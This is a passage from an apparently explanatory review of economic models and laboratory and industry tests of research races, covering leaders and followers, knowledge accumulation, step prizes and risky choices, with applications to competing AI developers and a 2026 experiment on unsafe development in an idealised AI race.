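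Such a deal isn't always available. Selling spares the follower from repeating work, and it keeps two laboratories going when speeding up a single one would be very expensive. But it also guarantees that the firms will go through the most expensive phase of the race, which they might otherwise have avoided. Grossman and Shapiro find that a sale is more attractive when the firms discount the future heavily, when costs rise steeply with speed and, if the follower would have stayed in the race anyway, when the prize is small. If the discount rate in the example were zero, the two firms' positions would be worth a total of 0.67 after a sale and 0.70 without one, so the leader would keep its result to itself.

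A government could instead grant a patent on the first step, which would force the loser out. Once one firm has completed that step, the patent usually raises the firms' combined profits because it ends the rivalry. But the prospect of a patent also makes winning the first step more valuable, so the firms compete harder for it. In the example, each firm works on the first step at 0.46 instead of 0.35, and the winner then slows to the lone developer's 0.36. Grossman and Shapiro find a range of cases in which the firms would welcome the patent after the first step but would have opposed the policy beforehand.

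The firms could also form a joint venture for the first step and compete only over the second. They would work slowly on the first step, at 0.20 each, and then at 0.70 on the second.

| Arrangement | Value to each firm at the start | Expected years to the finish |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry throughout | 0.180 | 3.1 |
| Leader sells its result, and the firms split the gain equally | 0.189 | 2.1 |
| Patent on the first step | 0.187 | 3.9 |
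| Joint venture for the first step | 0.203 | 3.2 |
| One owner for both laboratories | 0.253 | 4.1 |

All four alternatives are better for these two firms than plain rivalry, but some bring the finish date forward and others delay it. The joint venture barely changes the date, because faster research at the end makes up for most of the slow start. In simulations with large fixed costs or small prizes, Grossman and Shapiro found that a joint venture can leave firms worse off, because without it the follower would have quit and spared both firms the final competition.

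### A race over the gap

Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, studied longer races. In their main model, which they called a tug-of-war, a firm wins by getting a set number of successes ahead of its rival. Each success therefore moves one firm a step closer to winning and the other a step further away. At each step, the firms compete as they do in Lee and Wilde's model, paying for effort until one of them succeeds.

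With the cost *u*²/2 and no discounting, the pattern takes only a little algebra. Picture the positions in a row, with A pulling to the right and B to the left. Let *x*ₙ and *y*ₙ be their efforts at position *n*. As before, effort equals the gain from a success, and combining that rule with the value equations gives:

*x*ₙ² = 2*y*ₙ*x*ₙ₋₁ for A, and *y*ₙ² = 2*x*ₙ*y*ₙ₊₁ for B

Applying A's equation one position further right and comparing it with B's gives *x*ₙ₊₁ = *y*ₙ. In words, after A's next success A will work exactly as hard as B works now. It also follows that B's effort as a fraction of A's halves with each step A gains. If the winner is the first to get three successes ahead, the efforts are:

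| Gap | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader's chance of the next success | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 0.32 | 0.32 | 50% | 50% |
| One step | 0.32 | 0.16 | 67% | 81% |
| Two steps | 0.16 | 0.04 | 80% | 96% |

Both firms slow down as the gap widens, but the follower slows sooner and more. When the leader is two steps ahead, it works half as hard as it did when the firms were level, yet still has an 80% chance of the next success. An observer who saw only the leader's falling effort might think its position was weakening.

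Harris and Vickers' own worked solution has an even number of positions, so the firms are never exactly level. *On the Trail of Lost Pennies* (Hammond, 2022) reports that the follower's effort, as a share of the leader's, also halves in this solution as the gap widens, from 71% at the smallest gap to 35% and then 18%.

Closeness to the prize cannot by itself explain the leader's greater effort, because the example has no discounting and the leader works less as the end approaches. The expected cost of future competition also matters. A success for the leader moves the race away from the level position, where both spend most, while a success for the follower moves it back toward that position. Rasmusen gives the same reason for the leader's greater effort in his own model, in which a player can only be ahead, level or behind. He contrasts this model with Grossman and Shapiro's, in which the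 leader works harder because it is nearer the finish.

The position where effort peaks, which writers on these games call the pivot or the battlefield, doesn't have to be a tie. Harris and Vickers prove that two identical firms have an equilibrium in which each behaves as the other would in its place. Hammond adds that, for some cost curves, their computer simulations also seemed to show many lopsided equilibria. With five positions between the two ends, there would be eight of these besides the balanced one. Cao (2014), in *Racing under uncertainty*, finds the same discouragement of the follower in a version with continuous movement, for a wider class of cost curves and for firms that may differ from each other.

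In a long tug-of-war, a small difference in how much each side values the prize can greatly affect the outcome. In Hammond's version, each player stakes money at every step and wins the step with a probability equal to its share of the total stake. On a long board, raising one player's prize by roughly one part in ten thousand is enough to change which player dominates. The player with more to gain stakes slightly more at every step, the advantage accumulates, and the other player anticipates this and gives up. *From tug-of-war to Brownian Boost* (Hammond 2025) solves a continuous version, in which no equilibrium with spending based only on the current position exists unless the two prizes are exactly equal. Real rivals never value a prize identically, so the symmetry in the table above is fragile.

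### A race with separate distances

In Harris and Vickers' other model, each firm has its own number of steps to complete, and a rival's success does not push it back. The state of the race then has two dimensions, since three steps against two is not the same position as two against one. Grossman and Shapiro's race is the two-step case. Adding a third step to the earlier example, with 10% discounting again, gives these efforts:

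| Leader's steps left | Follower's steps left | Leader's effort | Follower's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A follower two steps behind works about a seventh as hard as the leader and has only a 12% chance of being the next to succeed. The leader, at 0.37, goes almost exactly as fast as a developer with no rival. So this race can end much like the preemption models do, with one firm under little pressure from its rival, but it reaches that point in stages and by luck.

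Harris and Vickers show that in this model too the leader works harder and effort rises as the gap closes, but only under certain conditions. In the tug-of-war, both results hold without those conditions. The table suggests why general results are harder to prove when each firm has its own distance to the finish. When the leader goes from two steps left to one against a follower with three, the gap widens, but the leader speeds up from 0.32 to 0.37 because it is nearer the prize. Effort rises as the gap closes only if the firm's own distance from the finish is held fixed. Grossman and Shapiro's proof covers only races with two equally difficult steps, so it does not apply to a race with ten.

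A firm can solve even a long race backwards from the finish, so, as Hammond notes, the equilibrium is unique under reasonable assumptions about costs, unlike in the tug-of-war. Harris and Vickers' calculations for races of up to ten steps showed one firm quickly becoming dominant, as expected. But when the firms were level, their effort unexpectedly swung sharply up and down as the number of remaining steps changed. It is therefore much safer to say that a race is fastest when the firms are level and close to the end than to say that it is fastest whenever they are level.

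### What carries the results

A known finish line gives the modeller a point from which to reason backwards, and in Grossman and Shapiro's race it is the reason the leader has more to gain. Hammond's 2022 game has no finish line, because its board has no ends and a player wins only by drawing ahead without limit. Leads still tend to grow in this game, because the player on the winning side of the battlefield, where competition is fiercest, outspends the other there. But the battlefield can be at any position on the board, since each position has its own equilibrium and the rules do not favour any of them. Without an agreed finish line, a model of this kind may therefore still predict that competition will be intense at some stage of the race, but not at which stage.

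The follower's discouragement depends on the winner taking everything. If completing the first step of the two-step race also earned a firm 0.1 immediately, as an intermediate AI model might by attracting customers, the follower would still have that 0.1 to gain, while the leader would already have collected it. The follower would then work at 0.32 instead of 0.25, and the leader would hardly change, going from 0.47 to 0.49. The follower would work as hard as the leader only if the first step earned about 0.44, nearly half the final prize. Konrad and Kovenock (2006), in *Multi-battle contests*, find something similar in longer races where the higher spender wins each step outright. When every step carries its own prize, a player far behind keeps trying and has a considerable chance of catching up.

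The firms must also see each other's progress, because a follower that doesn't know it is behind has no reason to reduce its effort. If it wrongly believed that both firms had two steps left, it would work at 0.35 instead of 0.25. If the leader kept working at 0.47, the follower's chance of catching up would rise from 35% to 43%, and the leader's position would be worth about 5% less. A leader in this model therefore wants its rival to know about the lead, whereas a company with a breakthrough might be expected to keep it quiet.

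Finally, work on an unfinished step doesn't count as progress in these models, so a firm that has spent three years on the last step is level with one that has just reached it. Doraszelski objects in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (2003) that each step is still a memoryless race. When Doraszelski let knowledge build up continuously, the follower could work harder than the leader. Early laboratory evidence also counted against the step models. Zizzo's patent-race experiment, *Racing with uncertainty* (2001), found that leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind.

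## 1990s to 2020s: assumptions that change who speeds up

In the two-step race, the leader's effort is 0.47 and the follower's is 0.25. Economists have since changed most of the assumptions behind that result, and some of the changes make the follower work harder. Unless noted, the examples below keep the earlier prize of 1, discount rate of 10% a year, and yearly cost of *u*²/2 for an effort of *u*.

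### Knowledge that counts before the breakthrough

Doraszelski's objection to the step race was that work on an unfinished step counts for nothing. In Doraszelski's own model there is a single breakthrough to make, and both past and current work help a firm to make it. A firm with current effort *u* and a stock of knowledge *z* has the hazard rate:

*h* = λ*u* + γ*z*^ψ

Here λ measures how much current effort helps, and γ measures how much past effort does. Each unit of knowledge adds equally to the chance of success if ψ is 1, and adds more than the one before if ψ is above 1 (increasing returns). Current effort also adds to the stock of knowledge, while a fraction of that stock fades each year as staff leave. Setting γ to zero gives the old memoryless race.

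If effort costs *u*^η/η a year, and *K* is the amount by which one more unit of knowledge would raise the value *V* of the firm's place in the race, the best effort against a prize *P* is:

*u* = (λ(*P* − *V*) + *K*)^(1/(η−1))

The rule's first term is the gain from winning now, and its second is the gain from being better placed if the firm doesn't win now. With η = 2, λ = 1, a prize of 1 and no value to knowledge, the rule reduces to the familiar *u* = 1 − *V*.

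A simplified case shows why the follower works harder. Suppose the leader's past work gives it a 30% yearly hazard rate on top of whatever its current effort produces, and the follower has no such advantage. Ignoring further build-up of knowledge, the leader's effort is 0.58 and the follower's is 0.73. The leader already has a more valuable position, so it gains less by winning immediately. The follower's next success would win the whole race, whereas in the step race it would only bring the follower level.

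Doraszelski uses the term "pure knowledge effect" for the leader's tendency to ease off. With constant returns to knowledge, the follower worked harder in all the cases Doraszelski reports, and the gap closed over time, but the leader was still more likely to win. In one simulation, the leader starts with one and a half times the stock of knowledge that firms eventually settle at, and the follower starts with none. If the race ends almost at once, the follower has a 14% chance of being the winner. Over the whole race, its chance is 28%. The leader can let its knowledge run down because it loses little of its advantage by doing so.

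Increasing returns can make the follower work less than the leader early on, because a firm with little knowledge gains little from adding a bit more, while a firm that already has some gains a lot. In Doraszelski's main example with ψ = 2, the follower works less at first but is sure to work harder than the leader once their knowledge stocks add up to about 60% of their long-run total. Across the wider set of cases with ψ = 2, the follower worked harder at every position in only 13%, but the knowledge gap shrank at every position in 68%, partly because the larger stock loses more to forgetting. These patterns come from 1,458 numerical solutions, minus a few that Doraszelski excluded as inaccurate, and are not theorems.

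The result that firms work hardest when they are level also depends on the returns to knowledge. With constant returns, for a given total amount of knowledge, the two firms together spend the most when one has far more knowledge than the other. With increasing returns, they spend the most when they are level in about three-quarters of the cases.

Doraszelski points out a weakness in the hazard formula. Because it adds past and current work together, a firm with a large enough stock of knowledge would win without doing anything more. If the two were multiplied, knowledge would be useless without current effort, and the leader would have more reason to work. In the simplified case, suppose the leader's past work makes its current effort 50% more productive but gives it no chance of success without that effort. The leader then works harder than the follower, at 0.86 compared with 0.78. An AI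 developer that uses its existing models to speed up research on the next ones seems closer to this case, so Doraszelski's model is weak evidence that a lagging AI company will try harder.

### When losing is costly, and when it costs little

A state that loses a race for a new weapon may end up much worse off than if nobody had built it, whereas the loser of a patent race just gets nothing. *Military Technology Races* (Koubi, 1999) gives the example of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s, which might have greatly reduced the value of the Soviet nuclear arsenal if it had succeeded. In Koubi's model, which was tested on American and Soviet missile programmes, the laggard steps up its research. Comparing two countries can show that a laggard sometimes speeds up, but it can hardly separate the effect of fearing a loss from other influences on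 defence budgets.

A year earlier, Koubi (1998) had found nearly the reverse in *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements*. In Koubi's race, the leader outspends the laggard, and both spend more when the laggard catches up, much as in Grossman and Shapiro's race. So a military setting alone does not produce catch-up behaviour.

Nor is a heavy penalty for losing. If the loser of the two-step race gets −1 instead of 0, the efforts become:

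| Position | Loser gets 0 | Loser gets −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Level, two steps left | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Leader, one step ahead | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Follower, one step behind | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Level, one step left | 0.70 | 1.32 |

When losing carries a penalty as large as the prize, both firms work much harder and the expected finish comes after 1.8 years instead of 3.1, but the leader still works harder than the follower. Effort depends on the difference between winning and losing, so if the penalty is the same for whichever firm loses, a prize of 1 with a penalty of 1 works like a prize of 2 with no penalty, except that each firm also gains a little by delaying the result. A larger prize doesn't change which firm works harder in Grossman and Shapiro's race.

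An unequal penalty for losing can make the follower work harder than the leader. If the penalty is 1 for the follower and zero for the leader, the leader works at 0.55 and the follower at 0.51. If the follower's penalty rises to 2, the leader works at 0.61 and the follower at 0.78, and the follower becomes more likely to have the next success. A follower that believes its survival is at stake, facing a leader that could accept second place, would therefore behave like the laggard in Koubi (1999).

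With the equal penalty, each side's starting position is worth −0.39, so both would be better off if the race had never begun. Each side still races because staying out while the other races alone would be worse, at −0.57.

The loser can also get a positive payoff if it can copy the discovery. The size of that payoff depends on the cost of imitation and on how closely the firms then compete for customers. The race with one step left shows how this affects effort. The right-hand column gives the speed that a single owner of both laboratories would choose, taking into account how each laboratory's success affects the other.

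| Payoff to the loser | Effort of each rival | Effort best for the two together |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.32 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1 (free copying) | 0.23 | 0.40 |

When the loser loses as much as the winner gains, the two firms together gain nothing from the discovery, so any effort is too much for them as a pair. When the loser can copy the discovery for free, each firm goes too slowly because it pays for research that benefits its rival just as much. Doraszelski describes this as a change from a preemption game to a waiting game. The change happens when the loser's payoff is about 0.64. At that point, losing is worth as much to a firm as staying in the race, so its rival's success neither harms nor helps it.

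When copying is free, each firm puts in less effort than the 0.36 that a developer with no rivals would. So if AI companies can reproduce each other's results quickly and cheaply, competition could in principle make each of them slower. In this example, competition has this effect once the copier gets more than about 64% of what the inventor gets. Copiers might well get less than that if customers pay for the best current model, since being first by a few months could then be worth a lot.

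### Prizes along the way

In the earlier two-step race, a reward of 0.1 for completing the first step raised the follower's effort from 0.25 to 0.32. In Konrad and Kovenock's longer race, whoever spends more on a step wins it and its prize. Oddly, a follower one step behind is much less likely to win the next step than a follower two steps behind.

Suppose the final prize is worth 100 to each player and every step pays 10.

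| Gap | What the leader is fighting for | What the follower is fighting for | Total expected spending on the step | Leader's chance of winning the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 110 each | 110 each | 110 | 50% |
| One step | 110 | 10 | 5.5 | 95% |
| Two steps or more | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% |

When the players are level, they compete so hard that together they expect to spend everything they are fighting over. Being level is therefore worth nothing, and a follower that draws level gains only the 10 for winning the step. A leader one step ahead would lose a position worth 100, so it fights hard to keep it. A leader two steps ahead can lose a step and still be ahead, so the step doesn't change either side's prospects for the final prize, and they fight equally hard for the 10.

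Step prizes seem to do much more to keep a follower spending than to help it win. The follower would otherwise stop spending as soon as it fell behind. With step prizes it never quits, and it wins half the steps when it is far behind. But to catch up, it has to pass through the position one step behind, where its chance in this example is about 5%. That chance reaches 25% only if each step prize is as large as the final prize.

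Players in this model can also spend more than the prize is worth. They disregard what they have already spent, so a player can spend close to the prize's full value at several separate points in the race. In some races without step prizes, where the players value winning slightly differently and each needs *n* steps to win, one player's total spending can approach *n* times the value of the prize, although this is rare.

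### No finishing line

Companies rarely stop competing after one discovery. In Steinmetz's (2008) *Competition, Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation*, a firm starts each research project with what it has learned from earlier ones and not yet forgotten. In Aoki's (1991) *R&D Competition for Product Innovation*, two firms go on improving a product indefinitely, and they earn continuous profits that depend on how far apart they are in the race.

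Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, asked whether the gap in such a race tends to grow or shrink. It tends to move in whichever direction raises the firms' combined profit, though not always, because their research costs also vary with the gap. If two level firms would undercut each other until neither earned much, for example, the gap tends to grow, because a dominant firm earns more than two level firms combined.

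Hörner (2004), in *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, found that a firm that is far enough ahead invests to put its lead beyond reach, while a firm that is behind invests to regain the lead and keep its position from getting worse. Unlike the two-step race, this model does not generally make competition fiercest when the firms are closest.

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) used a simpler endless race to relate the pace of innovation to how hard firms compete for customers. Two firms are either level or one step apart. If the leader moved another step ahead, the follower would automatically copy the leader's previous step, so the gap would stay the same and the leader has no reason to do research. Level firms do research to get ahead, and a follower does it to catch up.

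In one example, a leader earns 0.1 a year, a follower earns nothing, and the follower copies the leader's step for free at a hazard rate of 15% a year. Competition for customers affects how much the firms earn when they are level. They can split the leader's profit if they avoid undercutting each other, but they earn nothing if they compete all-out.

| Profit of each level firm, as a share of the leader's | Effort of each level firm | Effort of a follower | Share of time spent level | Advances in the best technology per decade |
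|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.13 | 48% | 1.47 |
| 25% | 0.21 | 0.09 | 37% | 1.54 |
| 0% | 0.26 | 0.06 | 29% | 1.52 |

Tougher competition makes level firms work harder, because getting ahead is the only way to earn a good profit, but it makes followers work less, because catching up would only put them into that same unprofitable contest. As competition increases, firms also spend less time level and more time one step apart. Innovation therefore follows an inverted U, rising with competition at first, while firms are often level, and then falling.

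In this example the U is very shallow, and its shape depends on how easily the follower can copy. Tougher competition slows innovation at every level of competition if copying is impossible, but speeds it up at every level if the yearly rate of copying is 30%. The model therefore gives no general answer to whether more competition means faster progress. It also can't be used to test whether leads grow, because it limits them to a single step.

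A race can also end before the work is finished. *Optimal Rules for Patent Races* (Judd, Schmedders and Yeltekin, 2002) models a contest in which the first firm to reach a chosen stage gets the exclusive right to complete the rest. If that stage comes early, firms rush to reach it, and the winner then works slowly through the remaining stages. Setting it later duplicates more work but makes it less likely that an inefficient firm wins by luck. Judd and colleagues find that awarding the right early is best for society when the firms are about equally good and rewarding the winner has few side effects. A government that granted one AI developer the sole right to finish a dangerous technology could likewise expect developers to rush before the award and the winner to slow down afterwards.

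### Followers that gamble

In the models so far, firms choose only how hard to work. Firms can also choose between a safe line of research, which progresses dependably, and a risky one, which may produce a large advance or fail. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, gives conditions under which the leader chooses the safe line and the laggard the risky one. Cabral and Anderson, in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, reach a similar result for patient players that are far enough ahead or behind. In these models, "risky" means that progress is uncertain, not that the research endangers anyone outside the race.

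Liu's *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) worked out when a follower will gamble and when it will quit. Each player pays a running cost to stay in the race. It can use a safe method, which moves it forward at a steady speed, or a risky one, whose speed varies around an average that may be faster or slower than the safe speed. Only the player currently ahead can make the winning breakthrough.

In Liu's equilibrium, a follower that stays in the race always gambles, however poor the odds. If it played safe, the leader could play safe too, and the gap would never change. The follower would then pay every month with no chance of winning, so it would do better to quit.

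Suppose, as in the first example of a race with one step left, that the prize is 100, staying in costs 2 a month, the leader has a 5% chance of success each month and the discount rate is 0.25% a month. Progress is measured in months of safe work, and the risky method's monthly result has a standard deviation of one month. If the risky method is as fast as the safe one on average, the follower uses the risky method until it is about 3.2 months behind, then quits. If the risky method is half as fast, the follower still uses it but quits when it is about 2.2 months behind. Without a risky method the follower would quit at once, so preemption by a small lead is a special case of Liu's model.

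The leader has more to lose, so in the same example it uses the risky method throughout only if that method is at least 9% faster on average. If the speed gain is smaller, the leader uses the method only when the follower is close to quitting, because a lucky month would then end the contest and an unlucky one would still leave a comfortable lead.

A laggard may even prefer a less promising method because it differs from the leader's. If both use the same method, they tend to succeed or fail together, and the laggard stays behind either way. A different method gives the laggard a chance to overtake, but because it is less promising, the leader will more often pull further ahead.

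Taking more risk doesn't necessarily mean working harder. In the two-stage model of *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, the leader invests more, while the follower is more likely to pick the riskier of two paths that need equal effort on average. Andrews, in *Two Ways to the Top*, finds that making long shots cheaper to try raises the follower's effort when the gap is large and lowers it when the gap is small. Cheaper long shots make it less harmful to fall far behind and less profitable to be far ahead.

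Liu also asks how a sponsor should divide a fixed sum to get the earliest success when the follower also has a small chance of a breakthrough. If the leader's monthly chance is 5% and the follower's is 1%, splitting 100 almost equally gives each player about 3 a month on average. This exceeds the monthly cost of 2, so both stay in until one succeeds. Giving everything to the winner would eventually drive the follower out, and is best only when the sum is too small to keep both in. Equal payoffs slowed the race when copying was free, but they don't in Liu's model because players can't reduce their effort without leaving.

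### Learning from a rival's success

Firms in the two-step race know from the start that both steps are possible. In real research they often don't, and a rival's success can show that a step is possible. Suppose each firm thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the first step can be done. Completing it would put a firm in a position worth 0.53, so its effort at the start is at most a third of that, about 0.18. Once its rival succeeds, the firm knows the step is possible and raises its effort to 0.25. Falling behind has made it speed up, although the leader, at 0.47, is still working harder. OpenAI's release of o1 gave other developers this kind of evidence about reasoning models.

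As months pass without success, everyone becomes less confident that the step is possible, and effort falls. Extra rivals can therefore raise effort at first and lower it later, since several failed attempts are more discouraging than one. Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026) add a delay between doing the research and seeing its result. Without the delay, investment stays constant until confidence drops below a threshold, then stops for good. If the delay is long enough, investment instead declines and firms take breaks. A break presumably lets a firm see how work already under way turns out before it pays for more. A developer that pauses spending has therefore not necessarily given up.

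A rival may learn that a step is possible and also how the leader completed it. If the first step leaks unexpectedly, the race speeds up, as it would if the leader sold the step. But if the firms expect every first step to leak immediately, neither has much reason to work on it. Each then works at a rate of only 0.11 at the start, and the expected time to finish rises from 3.1 years to 5.1.

### The assumptions side by side

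"Works harder" in this table compares the leader's and follower's effort at the same moment, so a follower can speed up after falling behind and still work less hard than the leader.

| Assumption | Who works harder | Do leads tend to grow? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step race, winner takes all (Grossman and Shapiro) | Leader | Yes |
| Past work adds directly to the chance of success, constant returns (Doraszelski) | Follower | No, the gap closes |
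| The same, with increasing returns | Often the leader early on, the follower later | Usually not |
| Past work makes current effort more productive | Leader, in the example | Not calculated |
| Losing is equally costly for both | Leader, with both faster | Yes |
| Losing is much more costly for the follower | Follower | No, in the example |
| Every step carries a prize (Konrad and Kovenock) | Leader when one step ahead, neither when further ahead | From one step to two, then either way |
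| No finishing line, gap limited to one step (Aghion and colleagues) | Follower | They can't |
| No finishing line, no such limit (Hörner) | Depends on the gap | Depends on the gap |
| Players choose how much risk to take (Liu) | Neither, but the follower gambles | Either way, until the follower quits |
| Doubt about whether the first step is possible | Leader, though the follower may speed up | Yes |
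| The first step leaks at once | Neither | No, the lead disappears |

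## Tests in laboratories and industries, 1994 to 2026

Small changes in a model's assumptions can reverse its prediction of who works harder, so economists have also studied how people and firms behave in races. The step-race models predict that the leader works harder than the follower, that effort peaks when the two are level, and that leads tend to grow. Researchers can see every choice in a laboratory experiment, but the prizes are small. The stakes are real in industry, where outsiders can rarely see how hard a firm is working or how far it has got.

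### Leaders, followers and ties in the laboratory

Zizzo tested Harris and Vickers' step race, in which progress depends partly on luck, and found only limited support for it. Level players invested more when they were nearer the finish, as the theory predicts. But investment rose with progress in general, for reasons Zizzo could not explain, so the increase may have had little to do with being level. Leaders invested no more than followers who were close behind. Rivalry also continued when the gap was wide, although in theory a distant follower almost stops investing.

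*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) found more support for the theory in a race without luck. This race resembles the one in which firms take one or two steps at a time and learn of each other's moves only afterwards. The first player to reach 16 points wins 20 units of money, and players who tie share the prize. In each round a player can invest nothing, buy one point for 0.2 units or buy two for 0.8. If both players invest, each gets an extra point, which represents what firms learn from each other's research.

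In equilibrium, two players who start level both buy two points every round. With the extra point, they finish in six rounds, and each spends 4.8 for half the prize. If one player starts two points ahead, the other should give up at once, and the leader should take fourteen rounds to finish and spend only 2.8. Rivalry should therefore more than double the speed of the race, but a two-point gap should be enough to end the rivalry.

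Kassab and Xie had 94 people play ten races each, with a new opponent every time. Players started level, two points apart or four points apart, and the races were either long or about half as long. Average effort, on a scale from 0 to 2, was highest among level players and lowest among followers:

| Position | Long races | Short races |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Leader | 1.47 | 1.54 |
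| Follower | 0.84 | 0.96 |

Each player started some races ahead and others behind, and Kassab and Xie compared the same player's effort in different positions, so the result does not come only from keener players getting ahead.

Followers were much slower to give up than the theory predicts, however. The averages below follow from how often players chose each level of investment:

| Gap in points | Follower's average effort | Leader's average effort | How often the follower invested nothing |
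|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.40 | 1.70 | 21% |
| 3 | 1.15 | 1.41 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.78 | 1.47 | 53% |
| Prediction for all three | 0 | 1 | 100% |

Being slightly behind slowed followers a little but did not make them quit. When they were two points behind, they chose the highest investment 61% of the time. They mostly gave up only when they were five or more points behind, and then they invested nothing about 94% of the time on average.

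Players who started ahead won about 95% of the time. This is weak evidence that leads grow, because the race has no luck in it and a leader who merely matched the follower's effort would win every time. The difference in effort is better evidence. It widened the gap by about 0.3 points a round when the leader was two points ahead, and by about 0.7 when the leader was four ahead.

These results may conflict with Zizzo's less than they seem to. In both experiments, players who were slightly behind kept competing. The results differ more clearly for players who were far behind, and luck could explain part of that difference. In Zizzo's race, a player far behind could still catch up through a run of successes, whereas in Kassab and Xie's race, such a player could catch up only if the leader slowed down.

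Followers also seem to have learned to quit. Among groups that played the long races first, followers' average effort fell from 1.10 in the first half of the session to 0.95 in the second. Among groups that played the short races first, it fell from 0.97 to 0.59. An AI developer can't practise on ten similar races, so the first half, when followers persisted more, may be the better guide to how developers would behave. But the whole prize was worth only five Canadian dollars, so persisting cost followers little money.

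The extra effort reduced the players' joint earnings. In long races that began two points apart, pairs earned about 20% less than they could have earned together, although the theory predicts no loss. Pairs that started level lost 27%, less than the predicted 38%, partly because many did not stay level.

Kassab and Xie also report that players invested more after a round in which they received the extra point. They interpret this as evidence that learning from a rival encourages research. But players received the point only if they invested in that round, so the result may partly reflect that people who invest in one round tend to invest in the next. The finding doesn't contradict the earlier example in which free copying slowed both firms down, because a firm in that example could copy without doing any research.

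### Endless races and temporary cooperation

Races with no fixed end are harder to predict. *Understanding perpetual R&D races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2010) tested such races, with many prizes, in experiments that drew on the models of Aoki, Hörner, and Harris and Vickers. In theory, a small change in the set-up can decide whether competition continues or one player gains an entrenched lead and total research falls. Participants responded far less to such changes than the theory predicts, and in most versions of the race one player gained an entrenched lead.

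In an earlier version of the paper, Breitmoser and colleagues reported that investment was highest when the rivals were close. They could explain most of this without assuming that people care about beating a rival. They used a quantal response model, in which players usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, and make a mistake less often the more it would reduce their payoff. This model matched the participants' choices better than one in which everybody calculates perfectly. If AI developers are similarly imprecise, the theory's sharp thresholds, such as the exact gap at which a follower quits, are probably less reliable than its broad patterns.

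Aghion and other colleagues tested their own endless race in 2018. Depending on how tough the competition was, level players split a monopolist's full profit, split half of it, or earned nothing. According to Kassab and Xie's summary, tougher competition raised research by level players and lowered it among followers. The earlier worked example showed the same pattern.

Kassab and Xie also describe an experiment by Silipo (2005) in which players could choose their research investment jointly or separately. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than players who started apart, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish. This fits the prediction that competition between tied players is most intense at the end of the race. It also suggests an agreement between evenly matched developers could be easiest to reach early and hardest to keep later.

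### Drug companies that did not answer each other

Testing race models on real firms is difficult because the models usually describe a single project, while many firms run dozens. When Cockburn and Henderson wrote *Racing To Invest?* (1994), they knew of only a few notable attempts, including Khanna's on high-end computers and Lerner's on disk drives. They obtained internal records from ten large drug companies, covering more than 17 years and broken down by research programme. They studied the search for promising new drugs, not the clinical trials that follow.

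Cockburn and Henderson found only a weak correlation between companies' investments in the same kind of research. If each company had matched its rivals' spending, these investments would have risen and fallen together. Even the weak correlation did not hold up once they accounted for scientific opportunity, because companies had sometimes moved into a field at the same time when it became promising, rather than in response to a rival. Neither changes in investment from one period to the next nor unexpected changes were correlated across companies.

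The companies also did better research when their rivals were succeeding. In a race where the winner takes everything, a rival's success should leave less to discover. Cockburn and Henderson concluded that knowledge from one company's discoveries was helping the others. Drug discovery was therefore probably not a winner-takes-all race, which is a reason to doubt that the step race describes this industry. It doesn't show that the model's reasoning is wrong.

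Weak correlations also can't rule out strategic behaviour, as Cockburn and Henderson acknowledge. In the two-step race, the firms' efforts move in opposite directions when one takes the lead and in the same direction when the follower catches up, so the overall correlation could be weak even if each firm responds closely to its rival. For the same reason, these correlations can't show whether followers gave up or pushed harder. Koubi's missile data at least distinguish the leader from the laggard.

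A programme's investment also changed little from one period to the next. Cockburn and Henderson think changing course may be expensive. The step-race models let a firm change speed for free as soon as its position changes, but a real firm has to hire people, build laboratories or close them. If it responds slowly, the data could easily seem to show no response.

### Choosing the dangerous option

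*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) describes a race in which speed is dangerous. Pairs of online participants played companies competing for "technological supremacy". In each round, each participant chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2.

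The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development. For a winner who had chosen it in every round, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The experiment tests which players are more willing to accept danger, rather than which work harder. Unlike effort in the earlier models, unsafe development in this game requires players to give up nothing up front. It even earns more points per round against a safe rival, 2.4 instead of 1. Its 1.5 steps of progress are also guaranteed, whereas a risky method in Liu's model makes progress uncertain.

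The results supported neither of the two main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered before collecting the data. They had expected fewer unsafe choices when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they had expected people's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice among six gambles, to predict how they played. From the second round on, participants in both the 60% and 90% groups chose unsafe development about 56% of the time. Participants in the group with a 10% maximum did so 64% of the time, but the researchers added that group later, and it had a much larger share of South African participants.

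The other findings come from exploratory analysis of 338 participants, so they are better treated as ideas for the next experiment than as confirmed results. The clearest is that players tended to choose unsafe development after a rival had done so. In a model that treats each influence separately, a rival's unsafe choice in the previous round multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 2.4. The link was weaker in a different analysis that accounted for each pair's typical level of unsafe play. For players who had just chosen safe development, a rival's unsafe choice multiplied the odds by only about 1.3, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

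The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. Participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often in the raw data, but the statistical models disagree about the effect of position. Of the four main models that include it, only one finds that being ahead significantly reduced unsafe play, and that estimate applies only when both players had just chosen safe development. The same model implies different effects in other situations:

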